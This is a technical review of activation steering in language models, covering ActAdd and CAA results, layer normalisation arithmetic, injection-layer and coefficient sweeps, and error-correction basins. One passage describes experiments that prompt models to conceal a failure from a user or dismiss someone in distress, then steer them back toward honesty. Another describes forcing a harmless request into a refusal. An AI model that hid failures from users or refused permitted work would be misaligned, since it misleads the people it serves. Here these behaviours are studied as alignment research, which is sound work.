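d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

which is the distance between the two groups in units of their typical spread. In the easily steered datasets, the groups formed separate clusters. In the hard ones, they overlapped, so an activation's position along the vector gave little indication of which answer the model had read.

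For most datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500, so too few examples can't be the main problem. The lengths of the activation differences were also distributed similarly in easy and hard datasets. Braun concludes that no single direction represents the hard behaviours well enough.

One of Braun's own results complicates this conclusion. When the prompts in a pair began with instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, the individual differences agreed much better, and ten pairs were often enough for a stable vector. Yet these vectors steered no more reliably. The pairs in a dataset probably agreed because they shared the same instructions, and not because the model represented the behaviour more consistently. High agreement is therefore a useful sign only when the prompts don't produce it artificially. (The test questions used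 the format without instructions, which may also have put these vectors at a disadvantage.)

Datasets that were hard to steer with a vector from one format were usually hard to steer with vectors from the others, and the correlations were often above 0.8. Agreement on individual questions was much weaker, and some formats were even negatively correlated. So the behaviour being steered largely determines how often steering fails, but the vector partly determines which questions it fails on.

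Braun also trained classifiers on the same activations, and these separated the two groups with hardly any overlap, even in the hard datasets. This is only weak evidence that the model has a direction separating the groups that the mean difference misses, because Braun measured the separation on the activations used to train the classifiers. With only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, some flat boundary can separate the two groups almost however the activations are labelled.

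The evidence for the two predictors is correlational and comes from 36 datasets in one model, all tested with multiple-choice questions. Braun points out that both predictors may depend on whether the model has a coherent linear representation of the behaviour at all.

### What a constant shift cannot express

CAA adds the same vector cv to every activation h, so it cannot move different activations by different amounts. Suppose that activations for refusing have a value of 1 along v and those for complying have a value of −1. Adding 2 to this value turns compliance into refusal, but it also moves the refusing activations from 1 to 3. No constant shift can set both groups to 1, or swap them, as would be needed to reverse the sentiment of any text.

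Other methods let the change depend on the activation. Braun describes one by Singh and colleagues (2024) that replaces h with Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector. They choose W and b so that activations with the unwanted property end up with the same average, and the same pattern of variation around it, as those with the wanted property. Such flexible methods have much more to estimate, so they can fit chance features of the examples and then fail on new text.

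Conditional instructions are harder still. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "I can say goose" from those for "Whenever I say the word goose I follow it with the special phrase aaaahhhh", and added the result before layer 10 with a coefficient of 7. The steered text contained something like a scream ("heeee-oh"), but only as part of the general breakdown described earlier.

The instruction calls for a particular response after "goose" and none elsewhere. A constant vector shifts the activations in the same direction whether or not "goose" has appeared. That shift might activate a rule already in the weights, because later layers can combine it with other information about the text. But this rule was made up for the example, so the vector would have to encode the trigger, the response and the connection between them. The example is also a harsh test, because GPT-2-XL may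 not be able to follow such a rule even when it is stated in an ordinary prompt.

In some representations, the length of a vector may determine what it represents, not just how strongly. Csordás and colleagues (2024, cited by Braun) found such "onion-like" representations in small recurrent networks, where different distances from zero along the same direction stand for different things. Adding more of a vector would then change the subject instead of strengthening it. This is less likely in transformers, because layer normalisation removes the overall length of the stream before each block.

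### How far steering supports linear features

Steering a single prompt is weak evidence for linear features. For almost any activation in a network, a small step in some direction makes a given output more likely, even if the network represents nothing linearly. We still need to explain why the same vector keeps working when the prompt changes.

Turner and colleagues' demonstrations alone don't quite justify their view that the results are strong evidence for linear features, because they chose the pairs that worked and showed most of them on only one or two prompts. Held-out tests provide better support. On the best of Braun's datasets, the vector shifted the model the right way on 97 per cent of new questions, which would be hard to explain if the model had no shared direction for the behaviour being tested.

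These results support the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis for some behaviours. They give little support to the strong version, because for other behaviours steering moved about half the questions the wrong way. Those failures don't refute linear features either, because a model could represent a behaviour linearly and the contrast pairs could still miss the direction, as the lower-case anger pair may have done.

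So far, researchers have to collect the activations to find out whether a behaviour has a usable direction. Braun calls it a long-term aspiration to predict this from a description of the behaviour.

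## Why the third prompt's content survives the addition

A vector that pushes many prompts in the same direction would be of little use if it erased their content, and how much it could erase depends on its size. On the prompt "I think you're", the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at a coefficient of 1 was about 0.6 to 1.3 times as long as the residual stream it was added to, depending on the layer and position. Turner and colleagues used a coefficient of 10.

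### What layer normalisation leaves of the prompt

Suppose the steering vector is as long as the prompt's activation and at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, adding it c times gives a vector √(1 + c²) times as long as the original activation. Layer normalisation shrinks the sum back to the standard length, and the prompt's component shrinks with it, to

1/√(1 + c²)

of its usual size.

| Coefficient | Prompt's component | Vector's component | Prompt's share if lengths simply add |
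|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.09 |

The last column uses the rougher calculation behind Turner and colleagues' figure of about 90 per cent (10/11) for the vector's share. This calculation treats the two vectors as if they pointed the same way. The two methods give nearly the same result for the prompt at a coefficient of 10, but the rougher one underestimates how much of the prompt remains at a coefficient of 1. Using the vectors' measured lengths instead of assuming equal lengths, the prompt's component keeps 61 to 86 per cent of its size at a coefficient of 1, and 8 to 16 per cent at a coefficient of 10.

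At high coefficients, the vector nearly overwrites the positions it is added to. Raising the coefficient further can then remove little more of the prompt's content there, which may help explain why the same vector still gave readable text at a coefficient of 2,000.

### Other positions, or the same vector

ActAdd can overwrite a position without losing the third prompt's content because it changes so few positions, and later positions may already hold copies of what it overwrites.

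The vector that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, comes from the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France", which are identical up to the last word. The subtraction cancels the shared words just as it cancels the marker, leaving only "Rome" minus "France" at a single position. The team aligned that position with the comma in "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to". Even with a coefficient of 10, the addition mostly overwrites the comma and leaves the words "eiffel tower" alone.

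The conspiracy vector seems to cover every position in the prompt, yet the continuation still gives a birthplace for Obama. But the vector's coefficient was only 1, and if it was about as long as the residual stream vector at each position, roughly 70 per cent of the prompt's component would have remained there.

CAA is closer to this second case. It leaves the user's prompt unaltered, so attention can still retrieve the prompt's content from its original positions. But at every word of the answer, the model must retrieve that content using a residual stream that the vector has changed. That stream must also carry information about the last word and the state of the sentence.

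A made-up example shows how this could fail. Suppose an attention head at the current word gives a relevant prompt word a score of 4 and an irrelevant one a score of 0, so the relevant word gets 98 per cent of its attention. If the steering vector adds nothing to either score but shrinks the rest of the query to 0.71 of its size, the relevant word still gets 94 per cent. If the rest of the query shrinks to 0.10 of its size, the relevant word gets only 60 per cent, and the head barely distinguishes it from the irrelevant one.

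### Room for many directions

Shrinking scales every reading of the prompt by the same factor, so it preserves their proportions. Interference instead changes particular readings. For example, a steering vector that overlaps with the reading direction for tense also changes the tense reading.

Unrelated directions usually overlap little in a space with many dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.025 for GPT-2-XL's 1,600 dimensions. Suppose the third prompt's activation has length 1 and a component of 0.2 along the direction that represents tense. Adding an unrelated vector of the same length with a coefficient of 1 would typically shift that component by about 0.025. With a coefficient of 10, the shift would be about 0.25, which is larger than the component itself. Near-orthogonality can therefore protect the prompt's content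 from moderate additions but not from very large ones.

Real properties don't have random directions, and models may need to represent far more of them than they have dimensions. There is room for this, at least in principle. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, construct a set of up to d² directions in which no two have a cosine larger than

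2/√d + 1/d

in size. For 1,024 dimensions, that is over a million directions with no cosine above about 0.06. The proof concerns directions that the researchers designed, so it doesn't show how an ordinary model arranges its own.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) steered an ordinary model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, toward poverty, toward feminine wording, and toward a mixture of the two. The mixture produced completions with both properties. This is better evidence of separate directions than the earlier love-and-wedding test, where each effect appeared on a different prompt, but a few sample completions can't show how often the mixture produces both properties.

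### Several texts in one pass

Turner's bolder idea in 2023 was that a model might be able to process several prompts at once in superposition, with their vectors added together. He dropped it because it seemed finicky and hard to test. In December 2024 he added a note to the original write-up that a recent paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had confirmed that a model can run multiple completions this way.

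The paper was probably *Superposed Decoding* (2024), which describes a way to write several drafts with little more computation than one draft takes. The model reads a normal prompt, and each of the k most likely next tokens begins a draft. The method combines these k tokens into one input and runs the model on it, which gives a single set of next-token probabilities for all the drafts. A simple model of word sequences then helps decide which token suits which draft. The method keeps the best k drafts, combines their latest tokens, and repeats.

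This shows that a model can make useful predictions from a mixture of tokens that no ordinary text contains, but it gives only limited support to an explanation of steering. The drafts share an intact prompt and mix only tokens that the model had already predicted as likely, whereas ActAdd combines unrelated texts and subtracts one of them. The language model also has help from the model of word sequences in separating the drafts.

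### What random vectors show

GPT-2-XL can still write fluently when the vector added to its activations has no sensible meaning. Turner and colleagues drew random numbers and scaled them to match the length of the anger vector at each position. When they added the resulting vector with a coefficient of 1, they could see no change in the kind of text the model wrote. One unsteered sample begins "I think you're right. I'm just not sure how to get there", and its counterpart with random steering begins "I think you're right. I'm just not sure how to make it work".

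A random vector ten times as long did change the content. The model began using female pronouns for Shrek, a male ogre, but the text was about as coherent as before.

The team also made a vector by subtracting the activations for spaces from those for keyboard mashing, "fdsajl; fs". It produced strange results even when they scaled it to about the length of the anger vector at a coefficient of 1, and at a coefficient of 1,000 the model wrote keyboard-mashing nonsense. So the direction of the added vector matters as well as its size.

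Their last comparison is harder to interpret. They ran dozens of prompts with the anger vector and with the random one, and measured the KL divergence of the next-token probabilities from the unsteered model's. For most prompts, the random vector changed the probabilities more. They concluded that the anger vector has more targeted effects.

Later evidence suggests the opposite. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned activations in Gemma 2 9B toward directions for wealth and gender, each computed from at least 30 pairs of prompts, and toward random directions. At every angle they tried, the meaningful directions changed a late layer more than the random ones on most of their 30 inputs. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes Gurnee's related finding that replacing an early activation with a sparse autoencoder's imperfect copy disturbed the predictions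 more than replacing it with a random vector equally far from the original.

The results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different models, layers and positions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim usually changed the last position of a short text at layer 2, while Turner and colleagues added the anger vector at the front of the prompt at layer 20. But because Turner and colleagues' comparison used only one steering vector, it is weak evidence that steering vectors in general disturb a model less than noise does. If random directions disturb models unusually little, comparing steering with random vectors also makes steering look safer than it is.

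### Dropout

Turner and colleagues mention dropout as one loose theory of why adding noise as large as the activation itself has so little effect. Dropout is a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero, so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them.

Dropout during training may have helped GPT-2-XL tolerate the added vector, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and the disturbance dropout causes is much smaller than a steering vector. If dropout removes one number in ten and scales up the rest, the disturbance is √(0.1/0.9) = 1/3 as long as the vector it acts on. A steering vector at a coefficient of 1 is about three times as long as that disturbance, and the anger vector at its usual coefficient is about thirty times as long. Dropout also has no preferred direction, so at best it trains a model to tolerate noise. And people steer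 Llama models too, although Meta's published code for them contains no dropout.

### Regions where small changes fade

Training seems to give models some tolerance to changes in their activations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moves the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's and measures how the output changes. In trained models, the output hardly changes at first, then changes sharply at a boundary. Models with random weights don't have these stable regions. The boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models, and prompts with different meanings tend to fall in different regions.

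After normalisation, adding a perpendicular steering vector amounts to rotating the activation, by 45 degrees if the vector is as long as the activation and by 84 degrees if it is ten times as long.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested rotations of this kind in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters. They took an activation from ordinary text, moved it in a circle toward a random direction, and passed every point on the circle through a few layers. The layers left points near the original activation relatively close together and spread points apart most at about 90 degrees on either side.

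This fits the random controls rather well. A random vector at a coefficient of 1 would keep the activation inside the forgiving region, and one at 10 would move it near the edge. But nobody designed the two experiments to match, and Finlayson and colleagues did not test GPT-2-XL.

Researchers found a ridge between two activations from ordinary text, where the layers pull neighbouring points apart. They describe each side as a basin that attracts nearby activations. On their account, later layers draw a steered activation into whichever basin it has reached, so a small push fades and a larger one gives a different but still coherent result. This would explain how a model can correct errors without undoing the steering.

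Their evidence that later layers correct errors comes from inserting artificial activations into the models. These were generated vectors with the same averages and correlations as real activations. Real activations generally grow a little longer from layer to layer, but the artificial ones often shrank. An activation shrinks only if a layer's output points partly against it, which is unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions. After more layers, the artificial activations began to grow at nearly the normal rate, which the researchers interpret as a return to more natural regions.

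*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar recovery. When the researchers shifted the residual stream off its normal path, it returned closer to that path if they made the shift in the middle layers than if they made it at the very start or near the end of the model.

Some of Finlayson and colleagues' evidence is causal. Pushing the activation at a single position into a "refusal" basin made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse a harmless request. They also adjusted the strength of a vector for Chinese so that each activation landed in the Chinese basin. This produced 19 per cent fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4 per cent more Chinese ones than a fixed strength did. The basins therefore affect how steering works. Showing that error correction keeps the text fluent would require switching the correction off and seeing whether fluency suffers.

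Basins also explain the text's coherence better than the survival of the third prompt's content, because an activation that lands in a different basin could still produce coherent text about something else.

### Correcting small errors without losing the prompt

For the content to survive, the model would have to remove small stray readings, such as the 0.025 above, and pass on the larger ones that come from the prompt. Theoretical work by Hänni and colleagues (2024) predicts something like this. If a network computes with more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap and constantly interfere with one another, so the network has to suppress the interference while preserving the real signals.

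Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for signs of such a mechanism. If a model is especially sensitive to individual features, a push split evenly between two features should have less effect than an equally large push along one. They measured how far they had to rotate an activation before the late layers changed by a set amount, and summarised the results with an exponent p. A value above 2 means the model has this special sensitivity, and a value of 2 means it has none.

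For directions made from contrasting prompts, p was about 2.3 across six models. For random directions and for the directions in which activations vary most, it was about 2. This is what the theory predicts, but the effect is small. If the two features are equally sensitive, their formula implies that an even mixture needs a push larger by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

which is 1.05 for p = 2.3, or about 5 per cent. The experiment supports the existence of correction that favours features. It doesn't show that such correction is strong enough to protect a prompt from a steering vector as long as its own activation.

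### Recovery in mid-answer

A steered model sometimes corrects itself partway through its written answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering every token of the answer toward an irrelevant topic. When Llama 3.3 70B was steered toward body positions and asked how to calculate a probability, it began with standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, but still included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes the bending of light.

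Such recoveries are rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved in 3.8 per cent of steered answers, and the four smaller models did so in under 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Most of the vectors came from sparse autoencoders, but vectors made from contrasting Wikipedia texts gave a similar rate of 3.6 per cent.

The model can correct itself by reading its own text, without detecting internal tampering. An unsteered copy of the model, given the off-topic openings to continue, corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model. About 95 per cent of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

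A further test helps explain why the answer stays on topic after a correction, while the vector is still active. Steered text with no opening scored 8.7 for relevance. With an on-topic opening as long as the corrected passage, the continuation scored 30.4. Text that followed the actual corrections scored 54.5. On-topic words earlier in the answer therefore account for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the correction's particular wording or from something inside the model.

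Some causal evidence points to an internal contribution. The researchers found 26 autoencoder features that responded differently depending on whether an answer matched its question. Setting these features to zero lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while switching off comparable random features did not lower it. But the quality of first attempts hardly changed, going from 26.3 to 27.4 points out of 100. These features help to produce restarts, but they don't seem to be what keeps ordinary steered text on topic.

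McKenzie and colleagues distinguish these restarts from the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate after researchers disable an earlier one. Their method counts only corrections written in the text, so it would miss this kind of compensation. The Hydra effect is causal evidence that later layers can repair the damage from losing a layer's output, but adding a foreign vector does a different kind of damage.

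### A model built to discard what it does not recognise

Mack and colleagues built a model, ParityTransformer, in which later layers have an explicit mechanism for discarding unusual material. It resembles GPT-2, but in each layer the input to the feedforward block first passes through a bottleneck, which rewrites it as a combination of 48 directions from a fixed list of about 33,000 and discards the rest. A vector along one of the listed directions can pass through, but the bottleneck mostly removes noise spread over thousands of directions, because the noise contributes too little to any one of them.

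As steering toward 100 concepts grew stronger, a ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters lost fluency more slowly than an ordinary model that predicts text about equally well. Its best concept score was about 0.23, against 0.18 for the ordinary model. Both are low on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means the concept is moderately present.

This comparison doesn't directly test whether discarding unusual components keeps text fluent, because the researchers steered the two models differently. They edited the ParityTransformer's features at every layer, with strengths from 2 to 10. In the ordinary model, they added a vector at one layer, with strengths from 20 to 75. They chose the method that worked best for each model, which is fair for comparing how well each can be steered. But the comparison can't show that the bottleneck caused the difference, since many small changes might also disrupt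 the text less than one large one.

Information can also bypass the bottleneck, because attention still reads the full residual stream. The judge that scored fluency was told to ignore relevance, so the scores don't measure whether the steered text was still related to its opening. A closer test would steer both models at one layer, with vectors of the same relative length, and score the continuations for relevance to the prompt as well as fluency.

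## How the injection layer changes the result

Choosing which of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers to add a steering vector to usually involves a trade-off. In the early layers, the activation on a word mostly reflects the word itself, so a difference recorded there contains little of the meaning that later layers compute. A difference recorded near the end may contain plenty of that meaning, but few layers remain to turn it into suitable text.

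In the earlier examples, adding the "Anger" minus "Calm" difference between raw embeddings, before the first layer, produced no noticeable anger. The vector that Sinii and colleagues added after the last layer mainly made answers begin with "To".

The division between words and meaning is only rough, though. Even at layer 20, the "I talk about weddings constantly" vector carried over a phrase from its contrast pair, which Turner's team found mysterious.

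Turner and colleagues write that the middle layers work best, but they added their love vector before layer 6, an eighth of the way through the model. They usually searched between layers 6 and 24, so their demonstrations don't show how well injection works in the second half. Their wedding experiments are more informative because they cover every layer.

### Weddings at every layer of GPT-2-XL

The team added the activation difference between "weddings" and a space at each layer in turn, with a coefficient of 1, and generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said". The vector worked even at the first layer. Its effect rose until layer 6 and then declined. At layer 6, over 90 per cent of continuations contained a wedding word, compared with about 2 per cent without steering.

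(The earlier placement test found only 0.70 wedding words per completion with the same prompt, layer and coefficient, so at most 70 per cent of its completions can have contained one. That test used "wedding" instead of "weddings", which may explain the gap.)

The other sweep measured perplexity on the essays about weddings and shipping. The two sweeps compare as follows:

| Injection layer | Wedding words in generated text | Predicting wedding sentences | Predicting shipping sentences |
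|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | already more frequent | no better | worse |
| 1 to 8 | peak at layer 6 | better | worse |
| 10 to 17 | declining | better | about as good as before |
| Near the end | declining | hardly changed | hardly changed |

The layer that produces the most wedding words is therefore not the least harmful one. The team suggest that adding the vector at early layers makes the model overuse wedding words, perhaps leaving it less able to discuss anything else. Counting wedding words can't reveal this problem, because each one counts the same whether or not it belongs in the sentence. The explanation fits the result at layer 0, where the vector produced more wedding words but didn't improve predictions of real wedding sentences.

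In the restaurant reviews, the "worst" vector worked best over a similar range, between about layers 6 and 18. Adding it later had little effect, good or bad. One reason may be specific to ActAdd, whose vectors reach the next word through attention. A vector added just before the last layer has only one attention block left to carry it there.

Turner and colleagues also suggest that abstract properties need later layers. They injected the love vector at layer 6 and the more abstract conspiracy vector at layer 23. This rule of thumb is plausible, but they don't report testing either vector across a range of layers, and the two vectors also differ in their prompts and coefficients. They injected the anger vector, which seems no more abstract than love, at layer 20.

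Layer numbers may not carry over between models, either. When the team repeated five demonstrations on Llama-1-13B, which has 40 layers, they kept GPT-2-XL's layer numbers. The two prompt pairs added at layer 6 worked, and the three added at layers 15, 20 and 24 failed. The later layers may have been wrong for the new model, but the prompt pairs also differed, and the team did not try them at other layers.

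### The best layers for CAA

Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer of two Llama 2 chat models, adding and subtracting that layer's own vector with a multiplier of 1. They measured how much this changed the models' answers to 50 held-out multiple-choice questions for each behaviour. The effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model, which has 40. These peaks are between 35 and 41 per cent of the way through the models, and they were in similar places for all seven behaviours.

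The best injection layer in the smaller model comes shortly after the behaviours become visible in its activations. In plots of the activations on the refusal questions, those for refusing and complying were mixed together at layer 9 and formed separate groups at layer 10. The other datasets showed the same sudden change.

The trade-off predicts this, because the model has to process the question and the answers before its activations can distinguish refusing from complying, and adding the vector soon afterwards leaves the most layers to use it. But the timing is only a correlation, and the researchers measured it on the same kind of multiple-choice prompt they used to make and test the vectors.

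The researchers then added the vector recorded at layer 13 to other layers. It still worked, and at some earlier layers it had a larger effect than at layer 13. A direction can therefore be useful before the layer where they extracted it, so even when a behaviour appears late in the activations, earlier layers may still be able to carry the information forward.

The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that by then the model may already have used the abstract information for further processing, so changing it no longer has the same effect. For a multiple-choice question, this could mean the model has already turned "refuse" into "answer B". A refusal vector added after that point would change information that the choice of letter no longer depends on.

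They offer this only as a possibility and did not test it directly. Later layers might instead represent the behaviour along a different direction, so that the layer-13 vector no longer matches. Vectors from layers further apart were less similar, but similarity fell more slowly in the second half of the model, which makes a sudden change of direction at layer 17 less likely.

Repeating the sweep with open-ended answers could test their explanation. If the drop happens because the model has chosen a letter, it might come at a different layer when there is no letter to choose. A more direct test would identify which layer first passes the behaviour to the position that produces the answer, and then block that transfer.

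The layers where CAA works best also seem to have changed relatively little when Meta trained the base model to be a chat assistant. The researchers made vectors from the 7-billion-parameter base model and compared them with those from the chat model. The similarity generally declined with depth, except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. The base model's vectors also steered the chat model well, especially between layers 10 and 15. This suggests that chat training mostly uses directions already in the base model, though it doesn't explain why those layers are good for steering.

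### The same coefficient at different layers

All these sweeps have the problem that a coefficient of 1 doesn't mean the same thing at every layer. Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that the length of residual stream vectors grows roughly exponentially through the model. In GPT-2-XL, it grows by an average of about 4.5 per cent per layer, which would make the vectors about eight times as long after 48 layers.

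Layer normalisation may be the reason. To replace old information in the stream, a block would have to cancel it precisely, but it can outweigh that information by adding something slightly larger.

Steering depends on the length of the added vector relative to the residual stream. Both the stream and the difference between two prompts' activations tend to grow through the layers, but the difference may not grow as fast. The numbers below are invented.

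| Layer | Length of stream | Length of the layer's own vector | Relative length at coefficient 1 | Coefficient for a relative length of 0.5 | Relative length of the layer-15 vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 60 | 24 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 120 | 30 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.20 |

A sweep over layers with a coefficient of 1 would add a vector twice as large at layer 5 as at layer 30, relative to the residual stream. The late layers would then look less responsive even if vectors of equal relative size had the same effect at every layer. The last column gives the relative length of a layer 15 vector added at other layers, as in the CAA transfer test. The vector's length stays at 24 while the stream grows, so its relative length falls faster than when each layer uses its own vector.

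Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge this confound. They equalised the vectors' lengths across behaviours but not across layers, to keep each layer's "natural" length. They chose the best layer using a fixed multiplier, then tried other multipliers at that layer. They note that a different layer might have performed best if they had tuned the multiplier for each layer.

The residual stream grows longer from layer to layer, so the layer-13 vector is longer relative to the stream when it is added at an earlier layer. This could explain why the vector worked even better at some earlier layers, but it explains the steep drop near layer 17 poorly. If Llama 2's stream grows about as fast as GPT-2-XL's, it is only 19 per cent longer at layer 17 than at layer 13, and the vector loses only about a sixth of its relative length.

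Relative length also doesn't seem to explain why adding the wedding vector at an early layer harms predictions about shipping. The team tried several coefficients at layers 6 and 16. At layer 16, they could raise the coefficient to 3 without making the shipping sentences less predictable, but at layer 6 even a coefficient of 1 did some harm. GPT-2-XL's residual stream should be about 1.55 times as long at layer 16 as at layer 6. Even if the wedding vector didn't grow between those layers, a coefficient of 3 at layer 16 would be about 1.9 times as strong, relative to the stream, as a coefficient of 1 at layer 6. So the layer itself seems to matter, at least for this vector.

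### Sweeps on newer models

A better sweep would try several strengths at every layer and measure text quality as well as the effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports such a sweep for Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers) and Qwen3.6-27B (64 layers). The researchers used system prompts that told the models to conceal a failure from the affected user or to be dismissive toward someone in distress, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

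Their vectors come from a classifier trained to separate activations on good and bad responses, but in three of the four combinations of model and trait they point in nearly the same direction as the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The exception is honesty in Qwen, where the average cosine similarity is 0.80. The researchers scaled each vector so that a strength of 1 equals the distance between the two groups' means along it at that layer. They tried strengths from 1 to 5, and a judge model rated each answer separately for the trait and for coherence, from 0 to 100.

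For each trait, they picked the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90 per cent of the coherence of a normally instructed model. The results for adding a constant vector at every token, including the prompt, were:

| Model and trait | Best layer | Trait score under the harmful prompt | Coherence under the harmful prompt | Trait score with a good prompt and no steering |
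|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 26 of 80 | 24 → 75 | 94 → 89 | 93 |
| Llama, compassion | 29 of 80 | 25 → 78 | 88 → 87 | 81 |
| Qwen, honesty | 32 of 64 | 31 → 80 | 94 → 93 | 94 |
| Qwen, compassion | 32 of 64 | 20 → 71 | 91 → 95 | 83 |

Steering worked poorly at very early and very late layers in both models. A separate comparison that didn't use the judge supports the choice of layers in Llama. The steered answers most resembled the normally instructed model's answers at layers 23 to 26 for honesty and at about layer 29 for compassion.

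Because the researchers varied the strength at each layer, their choice of layer depends less on a single coefficient than the CAA sweep does. Some of the confound remains, because the gap between good and bad activations may not grow at the same rate as the stream, so a strength of 1 can still be a relatively larger push at some layers than at others. The best strength for honesty in Qwen was 5, the largest they tried, so other layers might have done better with a higher strength.

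The measurements also support the idea that late layers contain information that is no longer useful for steering. In Llama, honest and dishonest activations were furthest apart, relative to their spread, at around layer 32, and they stayed well separated in deeper layers. Compassionate and dismissive activations hardly overlapped even in the early layers. Yet the late layers weren't good places to steer, and for compassion neither were the early ones. So a layer where a simple classifier works well isn't necessarily a good injection layer.

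Late additions also did more harm here than in the wedding test. When Herbster and colleagues added the compassion vector to Llama beyond layer 30 at high strengths, coherence fell severely, although layer 29 had been the best choice. Unlike a late ActAdd vector, this one changes the position that produces the next word, so it affects the output even if no attention blocks remain. Coherence may fall because the model has fewer layers left in which to fit the change to the sentence it is writing.

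Steering at the best layer can lower a model's exam accuracy even when its text stays coherent. At the settings Herbster and colleagues chose for Llama, accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 82.2 by about 13 points for honesty and 7 for compassion. Izawa and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen2.5-7B, where exam scores held up while coherence collapsed. The difference may come from where the vectors were added. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response, whereas Herbster and colleagues also changed the activations on the exam question. Herbster and colleagues did not report exam scores for every layer, so we can't tell whether a layer with a slightly weaker steering effect would have preserved more knowledge.

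Steering only the response gave much weaker results (honesty in Llama reached 38 instead of 75), but the best layers for the constant vector stayed the same. This makes it less likely that steering works best at those layers only because it interferes with how the model reads the harmful prompt.

### Does the middle-layer rule still hold?

In four Llama and Qwen models, the best layers for steering behaviour were between about a third and halfway through. In GPT-2-XL, the effect on wedding words peaked much earlier, but the layers that helped without harming unrelated predictions were 10 to 17, or about 21 to 35 per cent of the way through. These ranges are a rough guide to where to start looking.

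"Middle" is too imprecise to pick the layer, though. The halfway point of Llama 3.3 70B is layer 40, which is well past its best layers and in the region where strong constant steering damaged coherence. In Qwen3.6-27B, the best layer was about halfway through. Herbster and colleagues conclude that each new model needs its own layer sweep, although the sweep can concentrate on the middle band and use a small set of test prompts.

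The choice of layer also matters less with some methods than with others. Herbster and colleagues tested two methods that change a token's activation only if it is on the wrong side of the boundary between good and bad activations. These methods worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than adding a constant vector, which got much worse after small changes to either. Constant steering may therefore work badly at some layers partly because it also changes tokens that didn't need changing.

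### One layer or several

In all these sweeps, the researchers added each vector at a single layer. Panickssery and colleagues mention a method by Liu and colleagues (2023) that changes the attention activations at every layer, but don't compare it with their own.

Comparing injection at one layer with injection at several layers would be misleading if both used the same coefficient. A vector added to the residual stream stays there unless a later block cancels it, so adding it at each of ten successive layers with a coefficient of 1 puts about ten copies in the stream by the end. The total is similar to adding the vector once with a coefficient of 10, except that it builds up gradually.

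Gradual addition may be gentler because it would disturb each layer less, and the vector could change from layer to layer along with the model's representation of the behaviour. But spreading the vector over many layers also means adding it at some where it does harm or has little effect. The CAA transfer test suggests that nearby layers can share one vector, so adding it only in a band around the best layer might avoid most of these problems.

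Mack and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question, because they tried the two approaches on different models. A fair test would use the same model and vectors, tune the strengths until injecting at one layer and at several produced equally strong behaviour, and then compare how coherent the answers were.

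## How the coefficient moves text from unchanged to steered to broken

How far the coefficient can rise before the model's predictions get worse depends on the injection layer. At layer 16, the wedding vector left GPT-2-XL's predictions about shipping intact up to a coefficient of 3, while wedding sentences became steadily easier to predict. Turner and colleagues tried coefficients up to 4, and the model's predictions began to get worse above 3. At layer 6, the vector did some harm even at a coefficient of 1, and the harm grew sharply from there.

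The "worst" vector behaved similarly on the restaurant reviews. It favoured negative reviews most clearly at coefficients between about 1 and 2, and it again worked better and did less harm at layer 16 than at layer 6.

The limit of 3 applies only to the wedding vector at layer 16, because another vector may differ in length or point in a more disruptive direction. The sweeps use existing sentences, so they don't show at what coefficient the model's own text becomes incoherent.

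### Readable text at 2,000

The text GPT-2-XL generates can stay readable at much larger coefficients. Turner and colleagues added "Anger" minus "Calm" before layer 20 with a coefficient of 2,000. The prompt was about a dead dog and a refused pay rise and ended with "I'm feeling", which the model continued with "the stress of being denied a job because of it". The rest of the sample is odd but mostly grammatical.

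The team also took the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation, which had given readable text at a coefficient of 4, and added it at the same layer with a coefficient of 100. The text broke down ("I don't know what i n the being of it"). They could not explain why the larger coefficient did less damage.

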